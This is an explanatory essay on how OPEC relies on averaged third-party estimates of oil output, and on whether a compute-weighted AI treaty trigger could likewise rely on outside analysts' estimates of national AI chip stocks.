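# Third-party estimates in place of self-reports: OPEC's secondary sources and AI compute analysts

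## OPEC's secondary sources and the problem of counting AI chips for a treaty

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of oil-exporting governments that agree on limits on their crude oil output. Since 2016 they have set these limits with Russia and several other producers, in a wider group called OPEC+. Each month OPEC publishes a production figure for every country in the arrangement. Some members send it no data, and the others have reasons to misstate theirs. OPEC therefore averages estimates from outside agencies and firms, which it calls secondary sources.

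A treaty on artificial intelligence could run into the same difficulty. Its drafters might want it to take effect only once ratifying states held a given share of the world's AI computing power. Someone would then have to determine how much each state had, and every state would have an interest in the answer. Research groups and market analysts already publish estimates of the world's stock of AI chips. It is unclear whether a treaty could use these estimates as OPEC uses its secondary sources.

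### Quotas and the reasons to misreport

An OPEC quota is a ceiling on a country's crude production, in barrels per day (b/d). Enerdata's *OPEC+ keeps November 2026 production targets unchanged amid supply disruptions* (2026) gives seven countries' targets for that month, which range from 0.8 million b/d for Oman to 10.5 million for Saudi Arabia. Russia's target is 9.9 million and Iraq's is 4.4 million. OPEC+ calculates each quota from a baseline, a reference level of the country's output or capacity.

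The ceilings keep oil off the market, which holds up its price. Every producer gains from the higher price, including one that pumps more than its share. In its March 2026 report, OPEC (2026) put the average price of its basket of crude oils in February at about $68 a barrel. At that price, a producer that pumps an extra 100,000 b/d brings in about $6.8 million more a day.

A government that exceeds its quota wants its reported output to be low. When the group renegotiates quotas, it wants its reported output and capacity to be high, because a higher baseline earns a bigger quota. Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018) describe both incentives in *OPEC Oil Production Data*, a paper from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Riyadh. They also give an example of a self-report (a figure that a government supplies about itself) that is hard to believe. From September 2017, Iraq's oil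 ministry reported output of 4.36 million b/d month after month, with a single fluctuation of 2,000 b/d. Oilfields do not run that evenly, and Mollet and Al Muhanna see strong signs of manipulation.

Iraq has since provided a case of the opposite kind. In November 2026, it was preparing to ask OPEC+ for a higher quota (Cabral, 2026, *Iraq's oil revenues hit $8.8bn as it prepares to ask for higher*). It claimed to be producing more than 5 million b/d. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put Iraq's September output at 4.1 million b/d and its sustainable capacity at 4.87 million (Scott, 2026, *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push For A Bigger OPEC+ Production*). Iraq was therefore claiming to produce more than the IEA estimated it could sustain. The government was also seeking recognition of a capacity of about 6 million b/d, ahead of a review of capacity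 and 2027 quotas on 29 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Iraq Reports 3.6 Million-Barrel Daily Oil Exports Ahead of OPEC+ Review*).

The two incentives conflict. Iraq's target was 4.431 million b/d, so a government that claims to produce 5 million also admits to exceeding its quota by at least 569,000 b/d. According to Scott, Baghdad answered that its exports stayed within the limit. This is a weak defense, since the quotas apply to production, not exports.

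### One country in two tables

OPEC's monthly report has one table of production figures averaged from secondary sources and another, headed "direct communication", of the figures governments gave OPEC. These are Iraq's rows in the March 2026 issue, with the difference added.

| Iraq, thousand b/d | 2024 | 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary sources | 4,163 | 4,011 | 3,957 | 3,995 | 4,094 | 4,188 |
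| Direct communication | 3,862 | 3,775 | 3,632 | 3,751 | 4,047 | 4,140 |
| Difference | 301 | 236 | 325 | 244 | 47 | 48 |

Iraq's self-reported output is lower than the secondary sources' estimates in every column, as one would expect if it were hiding overproduction, but the gap doesn't prove that Iraq lied. Kurdish authorities have controlled some of the country's oilfields and exported by truck, as Mollet and Al Muhanna note, and that oil is difficult for anyone to count. The gap shrank to about 1% of output in the last quarter of 2025, for reasons not given in the tables.

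The gap is quite different for other countries. Kuwait's two figures for February 2026 are 2,582 and 2,580 thousand b/d, so the choice of table hardly matters. Venezuela told OPEC it produced 1,021 thousand b/d, well above the outside figure of 903 thousand.

OPEC judges compliance by the table of secondary-source figures. AOinform's *Саудовская Аравия резко увеличила добычу нефти* (2026), a Russian news item relaying an Interfax report, states that OPEC treats these figures as the official ones for quotas. In *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*, the oil analyst Rory Johnston (2026) tracks compliance using "official secondary source aggregate estimates". Both accounts come from outside OPEC, but its own tables also suggest that it relies on secondary sources. In the March 2026 issue, the direct-communication table has no figures for Iran or Gabon, gives no total, and omits the partner countries,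 including Russia. Only the secondary-source table covers all 22 countries, and a joint agreement would be hard to police without figures for all of them.

In 2018 OPEC used six secondary sources, by Mollet and Al Muhanna's count. Two were price-reporting firms (Platts and Argus), one was a news agency (Energy Intelligence Group) and one was a consultancy (IHS Markit). The other two were official bodies, the IEA and the US government's Energy Information Administration. They estimate a country's production mainly by counting the oil that leaves on tankers and adding what the country uses at home. OPEC has since changed the list, but it still publishes an average of the sources' estimates, according to Argus (2026), which remains on the list.

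A large gap between the tables can also come from a difference in definition. Saudi Arabia told OPEC that it pumped 10.563 million b/d in October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC+ oil output in October nears pre-Iran war rate* (2026). EconoTimes' *OPEC Crude Output Climbed to 27.16 Million Bpd in October* (2026) gives a secondary-source figure of 9.19 million, more than a million lower. But the Saudi government also reported its "supply to the market" as 9.203 million b/d, which nearly matches the secondary-source figure.

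Supply to the market usually means exports plus what domestic refineries and power plants use, excluding oil that goes into storage (The Express Tribune, 2026). The outside analysts and the Saudi government agreed almost exactly on this quantity. In August 2026, supply exceeded production instead of falling below it. AOinform puts Saudi production that month at 6.238 million b/d and supply at 7.122 million, which suggests that the kingdom was selling oil from storage.

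In February 2026, Saudi Arabia's supply stayed close to its quota, but its production was well above it. Whether a member is in breach can therefore depend on whether the agreement limits supply or production, even when nobody disputes the figures.

### AI chips, AI compute and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor made for training and running AI models in data centres. The best known are graphics processors from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend series. AI compute is the total processing capacity of a stock of such chips.

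Counting chips alone gives a poor measure of compute, because one chip may be several times as fast as another. Analysts therefore convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database of estimates, sets out the conversion. Take the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divide it by the same figure for the H100, and multiply the result by the number of chips:

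H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

The choice of unit changes how two countries compare. Suppose one country has a million TPUv7s and half a million H100s, and a second has 1.5 million H100s. Each has half of the chips, but the first has 65% of the compute, with 2.8 million H100-equivalents to the second's 1.5 million.

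The unit measures a chip's rated speed, as given in the manufacturer's specification, not how much work the chip does in practice. A chip in a crate counts the same as one that runs day and night. This is close to the Saudi problem of oil in storage, and a treaty would have to specify whether to count chips delivered, installed or in use.

### A treaty trigger weighted by compute

Many treaties enter into force after a fixed number of states have ratified them. Some also require those states to account for a minimum share of a relevant total. The Paris Agreement on climate change required ratification by at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It relied on emissions figures that the parties themselves had reported.

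A compute-weighted trigger would work the same way, with AI compute in place of emissions. Each country's national share would be its percentage of the world's AI compute, under a stated rule for assigning chips to countries. The treaty would enter into force when the shares of the ratifying states add up to the trigger. The reason for such a clause is that a state may not want to bind itself while its main competitors stay free, and that a simple count of ratifications could bring the treaty into force among countries with hardly any chips. The clause is hypothetical and does not come from a published text.

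Like oil producers, states would have reasons both to overreport and to underreport. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, the ratifying states hold 28 million, and the treaty takes effect when their share reaches 55%. Their true share is 56%, so the treaty should be in force, but a small misreport might make the share appear to be below the threshold.

- A state that has not ratified claims 2 million more than it has. The world total rises to 52 million and the ratifiers' share falls to 53.8%.
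- A ratifying state that wants more time declares 2 million fewer than it has. The ratifiers now appear to hold 26 million out of 48 million, or 54.2%.

Either misstatement would keep the treaty from taking effect, while errors in the opposite direction could make it take effect too early. If the ratifiers really held 27 million, or 54%, and one of them overstated its holdings by 2 million, their apparent share would rise to 55.8%.

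A government deciding how many chips to declare would consider more than the trigger. If the treaty then limited each country's compute in proportion to its declared stock, a state would gain from overstating that stock, much as Iraq gains from a high estimate of its capacity. A state would have reason to understate its stock if it had obtained chips in breach of another country's export controls, or if it did not want inspectors to know where to look.

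Later revisions to the estimates are a bigger problem for a trigger than for a quota. In January 2025, OPEC (2025) gave Iraq's average output for 2024 as 4,190 thousand b/d by secondary sources; by March 2026 it had revised this to 4,163 thousand. A revision of that size does little harm to an agreement that the members review every few weeks. But a treaty enters into force only once, so if a revision then moved the ratifiers' share back below the line, states would already have taken on obligations, and some would have grounds to argue that they were never bound.

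### What the outside estimates would have to satisfy

Three organisations are the most obvious candidates for secondary sources on AI compute. Epoch AI is a research group that publishes free data on AI, including estimates of how many AI chips have been sold and who owns them. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells analysis of AI data centres and the semiconductor supply chain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University that studies the security implications of new technologies, including chips.

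Their figures would be outside estimates, like those of Platts or Argus, because they would come from a body that the country being measured does not control. Whether a treaty could use them depends on three questions.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with many of its chip estimates, a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. OPEC's table gives only a single number for each country. But Epoch AI sorts chips mainly by owner, and in early 2026 it described their location by country as outside the project's scope. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, so the totals for companies such as Microsoft and Google, and the intervals around them, do not translate directly into national figures. Epoch AI's estimate for China also leaves out smuggled chips.

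Averaging analysts' estimates removes errors only where the analysts make different ones. An error they share stays in the average. Many oil analysts consult each other before they publish, and Mollet and Al Muhanna describe the result as "something of an echo chamber". Epoch AI says it relies to a significant degree on the public part of analysts' research. If a treaty averaged Epoch's estimate with one from an analyst Epoch relies on, it would count the same evidence twice.

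**Would states accept them?** A good estimate is no use to a treaty if a government whose share decides the outcome refuses to recognise it. All three organisations are based in the United States, and their funding would come under scrutiny once anything depended on their numbers. China could reasonably ask why American analysts should determine when it becomes bound. But governments do not seem to insist on proof before they agree to use a figure. Mollet and Al Muhanna concluded that none of the secondary sources' oil data could be verified, and that no more robust alternative existed. OPEC's members still accepted an average of those sources, although they have not always been happy with which sources were included.

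## How analysts estimate a country's oil output, and how far they disagree

Oil companies can meter the crude that comes out of their wells, but national oil companies in OPEC countries guard these readings closely and only sometimes show them to outside analysts. The agencies whose estimates OPEC averages therefore count the oil that leaves a country and work backward to estimate how much it produced.

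### From the tanker back to the well

The method is a simple sum:

production = exports by sea + domestic use + oil put into storage − oil taken out of storage

Exports are the easiest part to estimate. Every OPEC member has a coast and ships nearly all its exports by tanker, as Mollet and Al Muhanna point out, so analysts can track most of the oil through port contacts, loading schedules and ship movements. Domestic use is mainly what refineries process. Analysts tend to assume that refineries run at a steady rate, and adjust the figure when they hear of a shutdown.

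According to the trade magazine E&P, for example, Saudi Arabia's total supply (exports plus domestic use) in June 2018 was 10.579 million b/d, and the consultancy Kpler put exports at 7.62 million. That leaves about 2.96 million b/d for domestic use. Supply was higher than production that month, which suggests that the kingdom was selling oil from storage. Production was therefore 10.579 million b/d minus the amount drawn from storage.

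An analyst without the official total would have had to calculate the 2.96 million from its parts, including the crude that Saudi Arabia burns in its power stations. That amount ranges from 300,000 b/d when demand is low to 650,000 b/d at the height of summer. Anyone who used the low figure for a peak summer month would underestimate Saudi output by 350,000 b/d, which is only about 3% of the Saudi total but more than the Republic of the Congo produces. Iraq burns 100,000 to 200,000 b/d in the same way and, at the time of Mollet and Al Muhanna's study, did not release the figures.

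Storage can matter even more. In a footnote to its March 2026 tables, OPEC gave Saudi production for February as 10.882 million b/d and supply to the market as 10.111 million. The difference of 771,000 b/d went into storage, adding almost 22 million barrels over 28 days, or about eleven full supertankers. An analyst who estimated production by adding exports to domestic use would have missed all of it. The IEA warned in its 2018 glossary that its estimates generally had this limitation.

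### JODI, the governments' own database

Analysts can later check some of these guesses against the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), a public database of oil statistics that governments report about their own countries. Six international bodies, including OPEC, the IEA and the United Nations Statistics Division, started it in 2001, and the International Energy Forum now runs it from Riyadh. Each country fills in the same monthly questionnaire, which has 42 data points covering production, stocks and refinery use.

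JODI has two drawbacks for anyone policing a quota. Its data arrive about two months late, while the secondary sources publish within a week or so of the month's end. Its figures are also self-reports, so governments have the same incentives when reporting to JODI as when reporting to OPEC. JODI's managers acknowledge its limitations but consider the data reasonably reliable for many countries, especially the 30 largest producers and consumers.

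The secondary sources use JODI data anyway, especially for Saudi Arabia. Energy Intelligence told Mollet and Al Muhanna that it generally accepted the kingdom's earlier JODI figures at face value and used them as a benchmark for its next estimate. Other sources used the data to validate their own. Outside estimates can therefore depend partly on the self-reports they are supposed to replace.

### Tracking tankers and measuring tanks

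International rules require ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed. This Automatic Identification System (AIS) exists to prevent collisions, but commercial firms also collect the signals and sell them to oil traders and analysts.

AIS does not record how much oil a ship carries. The tracking firms usually assume a standard cargo for each class of tanker: 2 million barrels for the largest crude carriers, 1 million for the next class (Suezmax) and 600,000 to 650,000 for the one below (Aframax). They could refine this using the ship's draft (how deep it sits in the water), but crews enter the draft by hand and often don't update it after loading. Crews also enter vague destinations, such as "Suez". A tanker may load in two countries on one voyage, which makes it hard to tell whose oil is on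 board.

Trackers lose some ships because crews switch off their transponders to evade sanctions or because no receiving station is nearby. Iran has had both problems. Missing a single supertanker lowers a country's estimated exports for the month by about 67,000 b/d.

Analysts estimate how much oil is in storage from satellite images of tanks. Many crude tanks have a roof that floats on the oil and sinks as the tank empties. When the roof is low, the wall casts a longer shadow inside the tank, so an image taken at a known time shows roughly how full it is. Cloud can delay the images, and the method doesn't work for tanks with fixed roofs or for underground storage.

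In 2018 Mollet and Al Muhanna judged that these techniques were at an early stage. Most secondary sources used them only to check figures they had obtained from people. The techniques have since become more central to OPEC's system. In February 2025 OPEC chose as a secondary source the consultancy Energy Aspects, which combines conventional oil statistics with satellite and shipping data (Energy Aspects, 2025). The firm calls the result the most precise measurement of the oil market, but this is a sales claim, and the firm offered no comparison with metered output.

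The 2026 war with Iran has made oil shipments harder to track. Gulf exporters have moved oil from ship to ship to get around the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and many tankers pass through the strait without broadcasting their positions. In November 2026, Johnston calculated from visible shipments that Middle Eastern production was 3 to 4 million b/d below its pre-war level. He advised treating this as an upper limit on the loss, because analysts would probably discover some of the missing cargoes later. Satellites and transponders have made estimates faster and more detailed, but producers can still hide cargoes, at least temporarily.

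### What the secondary sources told KAPSARC

Mollet and Al Muhanna based their study on interviews with the six organisations whose production estimates OPEC averaged at the time, and on documents those organisations supplied. Only Platts and Argus had published their methods. Both are subject to an international code for firms that report oil prices, but the code does not cover their production figures, and no outside body examined how they estimated production.

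The six work in much the same way. They add domestic use to exports, then adjust the result using information from officials, oil companies, traders and port staff. Some of this information is imprecise. Energy Intelligence's contacts, for example, might say only "a bit more than last month".

Yet their monthly estimates of OPEC's total output in 2016 differed by as much as 1.5 million b/d, or between 4% and 5% of the total. When two estimates are that far apart, at least one is wrong by 750,000 b/d or more. Mollet and Al Muhanna looked for a difference in method that could explain the spread but did not find one.

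The spread may also understate the uncertainty. Analysts at the EIA and IHS Markit told the researchers that they talked to other organisations that produce estimates before settling on their own figures. All the sources can also see many of the others' published figures and may revise theirs in response. Estimates can converge this way without becoming more accurate.

Accuracy also seems to depend on how much attention a country attracts. Platts, Argus and Energy Intelligence work like newsrooms and put more effort into countries in the news. All three stressed their strength in estimating Iraqi, Libyan and Venezuelan output. Qatar, then still an OPEC member, made little news, and estimates of its output usually stayed flat even when a shutdown had reduced actual production. Where foreign companies share ownership of the oilfields, as in Nigeria and Algeria, the sources say they have confidential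 contacts inside those companies. Iran's officials don't talk to the press, and the EIA admitted it had trouble estimating output in both Iran and Venezuela.

The study has limits. The sources described their own methods, and the researchers had no metered data to test the results against, so they called the figures unverifiable. One source might well be better than the rest on a given country, but nobody could prove it. KAPSARC is also a Saudi institution, so it isn't neutral when its paper describes Saudi data as increasingly trusted and reports signs of manipulation in Iraqi data, though OPEC's tables lend this contrast some support.

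### Is condensate crude oil?

Analysts disagree partly about what to count. Condensate is a very light liquid that usually comes up as a by-product of natural gas. OPEC leaves it out of its crude figures, while the EIA counts condensate as crude if producers mix it into the crude stream. This matters to any OPEC member with a quota, because barrels classified as condensate don't count toward the quota.

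Some fields produce a liquid that analysts could classify as either ultra-light crude or condensate, including two large ones in Nigeria, Agbami and Akpo. The IEA began counting the liquid from these two as condensate in 2016, while Energy Intelligence kept it in Nigeria's crude total. The difference comes from classification, not from an error in measurement, so better satellite data would not resolve it.

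Blending also complicates estimates based on tanker cargoes. Many producers mix condensate into their crude before export, so an analyst who counts tankers counts both. Venezuela thins its extra-heavy crude with lighter liquids, usually imported naphtha, and exports the mixture. An analyst who doesn't subtract the imported liquids would count them as Venezuelan output.

A treaty could prevent this kind of disagreement by fixing the definition in advance. Compute has borderline cases too, such as older chips and chips that run games as well as AI models.

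### Three countries inside their quotas, or outside them

OPEC+ stopped using the IEA's data in 2022, but the agency still publishes its own estimates, which sometimes differ from OPEC's average on which members are keeping to the agreement. The table below compares the two with the output targets as the IEA calculated them, which include extra cuts that some members owed for earlier overproduction. The figures for August 2025 come from the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) and Shafaq News' *OPEC oil producers* (2025), and those for December from the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) and OPEC's March 2026 tables.

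| Million b/d | Target | OPEC's average | IEA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, August 2025 | 4.04 | 4.015 | 4.55 |
| UAE, August 2025 | 3.26 | 3.255 | 3.43 |
| Kuwait, August 2025 | 2.49 | 2.492 | 2.68 |
| Saudi Arabia, August 2025 | 9.76 | 9.709 | 9.68 |
| Iraq, December 2025 | 4.15 | 4.119 | 4.34 |
| UAE, December 2025 | 3.40 | 3.376 | 3.64 |
| Kuwait, December 2025 | 2.58 | 2.576 | 2.54 |
| Saudi Arabia, December 2025 | 10.10 | 10.073 | 9.70 |

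In August 2025, OPEC's average put Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait at or just below their targets. The IEA estimated that all three were over target, Iraq by about half a million barrels a day. The Iraqi government reported an average of 3.751 million b/d for that quarter. The highest and lowest figures for Iraq differed by about 0.8 million b/d, or a fifth of its output. Oil from the Kurdish region may explain some of the difference.

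The IEA does not always come out higher. In December its estimate for Saudi Arabia was more than 370,000 b/d below OPEC's average.

OPEC's averages are also close to the targets, within about 50,000 b/d in all eight rows. These governments may have produced what they agreed to, in which case the IEA was wrong, or the secondary sources may rely on officials who know the targets. Reliance on officials can't fully explain the match, because the same sources also report large breaches. They put Kazakhstan's output at 1.855 million b/d in the third quarter of 2025, when the IEA gave the country's August target as 1.53 million.

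Whichever explanation is right, whether three governments were in breach depended on whose estimates were used. If a treaty took effect only when compute reached a set level, the choice of estimator could also determine whether the treaty was in force.

### When the sources switch to the government's measure

The sharpest recent dispute between the IEA and a producer was mainly about whether to count the oil produced or the oil marketed. Saudi Arabia raised its output in June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran. The IEA estimated that output at 9.8 million b/d, 430,000 above the country's target. The Saudi energy ministry replied that the country had marketed only 9.352 million b/d and had complied in full, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia complying fully with voluntary OPEC+ target, energy ministry says* (2025).

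The two figures are compatible. EnterpriseAM's *IEA, Energy Ministry tell different tales on June oil output* reports that the IEA's figure included about 450,000 b/d that went into storage. Without this oil, the IEA's figure is 9.35 million b/d. Some of the extra barrels had gone abroad, including an additional 5 million to storage connected with the Sumed pipeline in Egypt. The ministry argued that oil it had moved but not sold should not count against the quota.

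Energy Connects' *Saudis Ask OPEC Watchers for Data Change to Meet Quota* (2025) cites people at several of the firms that supply OPEC's output figures, who said Riyadh had asked them to submit a lower figure for June based on supply to the market. Such requests are unusual. The Saudi energy ministry announced that it had briefed all eight secondary sources on the June data (Saudi Gazette, 2025).

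OPEC then published a secondary-source average of 9.36 million b/d. That matched what the kingdom had reported as supply to the market and was below the 9.75 million it had reported as production, according to S&P Global's *OPEC sees strong demand for its barrels* (2025). Platts, part of S&P Global, had estimated 9.54 million. If Platts submitted that number and OPEC weighted all eight sources equally, the other seven averaged about 9.33 million, so most of them must have left out the oil in storage. Argus bases its published estimates on production at the wellhead.

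The change seems to have lasted. For February 2026, the secondary-source average for Saudi Arabia was 10.110 million b/d, only 1,000 b/d below the kingdom's own supply figure. The gaps in the previous two months were 11,000 and 14,000 b/d. Analysts who have to guess at cargo sizes and at the crude burned in power stations should not be able to get this close on their own. The simplest explanation is that many of them accept the ministry's number. If so, the average is no longer much of a check on that number, though the number may well be right.

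OPEC's main tables can leave out information that matters to anyone who wants to know about production rather than sales. In August 2026 Saudi production fell by 1.9 million b/d in a month, to its lowest level since 1990. Johnston (2026) pointed out in *OPEC+ Data Deck (September 2026)* that OPEC disclosed this in a footnote and left it out of its main tables.

### Do the self-reports lean the way the incentives do?

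OPEC's March 2026 report allows a comparison for ten members up to the last month before the war. The ten include the UAE, which left OPEC on 1 May 2026, according to the EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026).

| 2025 average, thousand b/d | Secondary sources | Self-report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela (exempt from cuts) | 937 | 1,081 | +15.4% |
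| Libya (exempt from cuts) | 1,296 | 1,372 | +5.9% |
| Congo | 260 | 269 | +3.5% |
| Algeria | 934 | 936 | +0.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9,471 | 9,480 | +0.1% |
| Kuwait | 2,475 | 2,470 | −0.2% |
| UAE | 3,142 | 3,119 | −0.7% |
| Nigeria | 1,510 | 1,453 | −3.8% |
| Iraq | 4,011 | 3,775 | −5.9% |
| Equatorial Guinea | 53 | 46 | −13.2% |

The ten countries' self-reports add up to only 0.4% less than the outside estimates. This agreement is misleading because Venezuela and Libya report more than the outside estimates, which offsets Iraq reporting less. Quotas and treaty shares depend on each country's figure being right.

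The direction of the gaps fits the countries' incentives fairly well. Venezuela and Libya both reported more than the outside sources estimated. They had no output limits, so they had no excess output to hide, and a high figure might help them when the group next sets quotas. Among the eight countries with limits, the three largest gaps in barrels are Iraq's, Nigeria's and the UAE's, and all three governments reported less than the outside sources estimated.

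These gaps also persist, changing sign less often than random errors would. In OPEC's January 2025 report, Iraq's self-reported average for 2023 was 171,000 b/d below the outside figure, Nigeria's was 128,000 below and Venezuela's was 34,000 above.

This pattern does not prove bias, because ten countries are a small sample and differences in definitions could explain part of it. If some sources count Agbami and Akpo as crude and the Nigerian government does not, Nigeria would appear to underreport even if it had misreported nothing. The naphtha in Venezuela's exports does not explain its gap as easily, because it would raise the outside estimate, which is lower than the government's. A proper test would need a measurement that neither the governments nor the analysts had influenced.

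Mollet and Al Muhanna observed in 2018 that academic researchers treated the secondary sources' estimates as if they were primary data, and that nobody had published a paper on how the sources produced them.

A change of incentive within one country is more informative than a comparison between countries, and Iraq's incentive changed recently. In February 2026 Iraq reported output 48,000 b/d below the outside estimate. In November, while seeking a higher quota, it claimed more than 5 million b/d. EconoTimes gave the secondary-source figure for October as 4.49 million. Iraq made its claim publicly rather than in OPEC's table, and the months do not match exactly. Even so, Iraq went from slightly below the outside estimate to about half a million barrels a day above it, just as a high number became more useful to it than a low one.

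## What OPEC members did when they disliked the outside figures

Iraq and other members had disputed the outside figures before November 2026. OPEC governments have kept auditors out, voted agencies off the list of secondary sources, delayed decisions and, in Angola's case, left the organization. They tolerate much more when a figure only describes last month's output than when it will set next year's quota.

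### Accountants in the 1980s and Iraq in 2016

In late 1984, several OPEC members were selling more than their share of the group's 16 million b/d ceiling. Ministers first tried an audit, hiring a Dutch accounting firm, Klynveld Kraayenhof, to check members' output, exports and prices. The accountants depended on governments for access and documents, which by most accounts some governments did not provide. The audit did not stop the overproduction. Saudi Arabia had cut its own output to hold up the price, but it gave up in the second half of 1985 and began to pump more. The price collapsed in 1986.

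Secondary sources are appealing in large part because an outside analyst can count tankers without anyone's permission. *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* (Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova, 2025) describes OPEC's use of them as a legacy of old disputes over how much oil members said they were producing.

Iraq challenged OPEC's secondary sources in 2016. OPEC had agreed in Algiers that September to cut output, but members still had to settle the baseline for each country's cut. Iraq's oil minister, Jabbar al-Luaibi, rejected the secondary sources' estimate of about 4.2 million b/d and gave a figure of about 4.7 million. A 5% cut from his figure would have left Iraq with 475,000 b/d more than the same cut from the secondary sources' estimate. The ministry then released production figures for each field to support its case.

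Iraq lost the dispute in the agreement of 30 November 2016, but by less than it might have, because the outside estimates had moved most of the way toward its own number. Either Iraq was pumping more or the ministry's field data had persuaded some analysts. Iraq accepted a baseline of 4.561 million b/d, the secondary sources' average for October, and a cut of 210,000 b/d, which left a ceiling of 4.351 million. From September 2017 it reported a suspiciously steady 4.36 million b/d, almost exactly the ceiling.

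### How ministers changed the list

The IEA stayed on OPEC's list of secondary sources for years although it represents oil-consuming countries, which want cheap oil. On 30 March 2022 a technical committee of OPEC+ delegates stopped using its estimates to judge compliance, according to Argus Media's *Opec mulls removing IEA as secondary source* (2022). S&P Global (2022) reported that OPEC's ministers voted the next day to drop the estimates from the organisation's monthly report too. Two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, replaced the agency.

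Unnamed people close to the talks gave the reasons. One told Argus that the IEA had "compromised their technical analysis to fit their narrative", and complained that it revised its numbers often and that they differed too much from those of other agencies. The person cited a large revision in February 2022 to current and past oil demand figures. Delegates who spoke to S&P Global said the IEA was biased against fossil fuels, above all in its net-zero roadmap, which said that new investment in oil production should stop if the world was to contain climate change. They also resented the agency's director, Fatih Birol, for urging OPEC+ to pump more. The ministers voted minutes after OPEC+ had approved an increase of 432,000 b/d for May, which was less than the IEA had lobbied for.

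The IEA called its information "rigorous and objective" and made its monthly survey of OPEC+ production free to the public, according to Argus Media's *IEA hits back after its data are ditched by Opec+* (2022).

The delegates' case against the IEA's output figures was weak. They pointed to a revision of demand data but named no country whose production the IEA had misjudged. Distance from the other agencies' figures is a poor test of accuracy, since the agencies consult one another. Punishing it is also worrying, because analysts who see a source dropped for differing from the others have a reason to move their own estimates closer to the average. Argus and S&P Global, which reported the affair, are themselves secondary sources, so neither was disinterested.

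The next change, on 3 February 2025, was quieter. The ministerial committee that monitors the OPEC+ agreement dropped the EIA and Rystad, which had been a source for less than three years, and added Kpler, OilX (which belongs to Energy Aspects) and ESAI. MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy, reported that the committee was unanimous. There was a technical case for the change, since the EIA had admitted trouble with Iran and Venezuela, and Kpler and OilX specialise in tracking cargoes.

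| Secondary source | 2018 | From March 2022 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy Intelligence | yes | yes | yes |
| Platts | yes | yes | yes |
| IHS Markit | yes | yes | yes |
| IEA | yes | – | – |
| EIA | yes | yes | – |
| Wood Mackenzie | – | yes | yes |
| Rystad Energy | – | yes | – |
| Kpler | – | – | yes |
| OilX | – | – | yes |
| ESAI | – | – | yes |
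| Number of sources | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The total of eight matches the number the Saudi energy ministry gave in summer 2025. Platts and IHS Markit both belong to S&P Global, so one company seems to supply a quarter of the average. The list no longer includes a public body. All eight sources are businesses that sell data or advice to the oil industry, and OPEC members' national oil companies are large potential customers.

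If the IEA's estimate of Iraqi output in August 2025 had counted as a ninth source, with equal weights, OPEC's average would have been:

(8 × 4.015 + 4.55) ÷ 9 = 4.074 million b/d

That is 34,000 b/d above Iraq's target, while the actual average was 25,000 below it. The same calculation moves the UAE from 5,000 below its target to 14,000 above. The IEA may have been wrong about both countries, but a 2022 vote over what delegates called the agency's politics still changed Iraq's record three years later.

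### Angola leaves

Until recently, ministers bargained over baselines. For most OPEC+ members, the baseline was output in October 2018, when production was fairly unrestricted, according to PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand*. Fields decline, some by as much as 8% a year, and after the pandemic many members could not get back to their 2018 level. The UAE, by contrast, had invested in new capacity and argued from 2021 that its baseline was too low.

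In June 2023 the ministers raised the UAE's baseline and lowered those of several declining producers. They left the 2024 figures for Angola, Nigeria and the Republic of the Congo to an outside review by IHS Markit, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad, all of which were secondary sources at the time.

The results came in November. Angola wanted a quota of 1.18 million b/d and got 1.11 million. Nigeria got 1.5 million, up from the provisional 1.38 million ministers had set in June, and stayed in OPEC. Angola announced in December that it was leaving, and its membership ended on 1 January 2024 after 16 years.

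Angola's quota was 70,000 b/d, or about 6%, below what it had asked for. Analysts often disagree by that much about a country's monthly output. Angola had tolerated such estimates for years, some of them from the same firms, but it left OPEC when the group used those firms' judgement to set its quota.

### What DeGolyer and MacNaughton measured

OPEC+ then applied outside assessment to all its members. An earlier plan had called for three external assessors, and in May 2025 the group told OPEC's Secretariat to develop a mechanism for the assessments, according to S&P Global (2025). Ministers approved the mechanism on 30 November 2025. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, counted that day among the most successful of his career. He called the system "fair and transparent", according to *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025), an account on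 the website of the assessor, DeGolyer and MacNaughton.

The assessor, a petroleum consultancy in Dallas, had to estimate each country's maximum sustainable capacity. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that OPEC defines this as the highest average rate of crude production that a country can reach within 90 days and then hold for a full year, with planned maintenance included. This definition is stricter than a plant's design capacity, which does not account for ageing wells, and stricter than the IEA's measure, which also allows 90 days but requires only an "extended period" of production afterward.

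Under the old baselines, a country could agree to a cut without producing less. PE Media Network gives the example of a country with a baseline of 2 million b/d that can produce only 1.8 million. It can agree to "cut" 100,000 b/d, take a quota of 1.9 million and keep producing at full capacity. If its baseline equalled its true capacity, the same cut would require it to reduce production.

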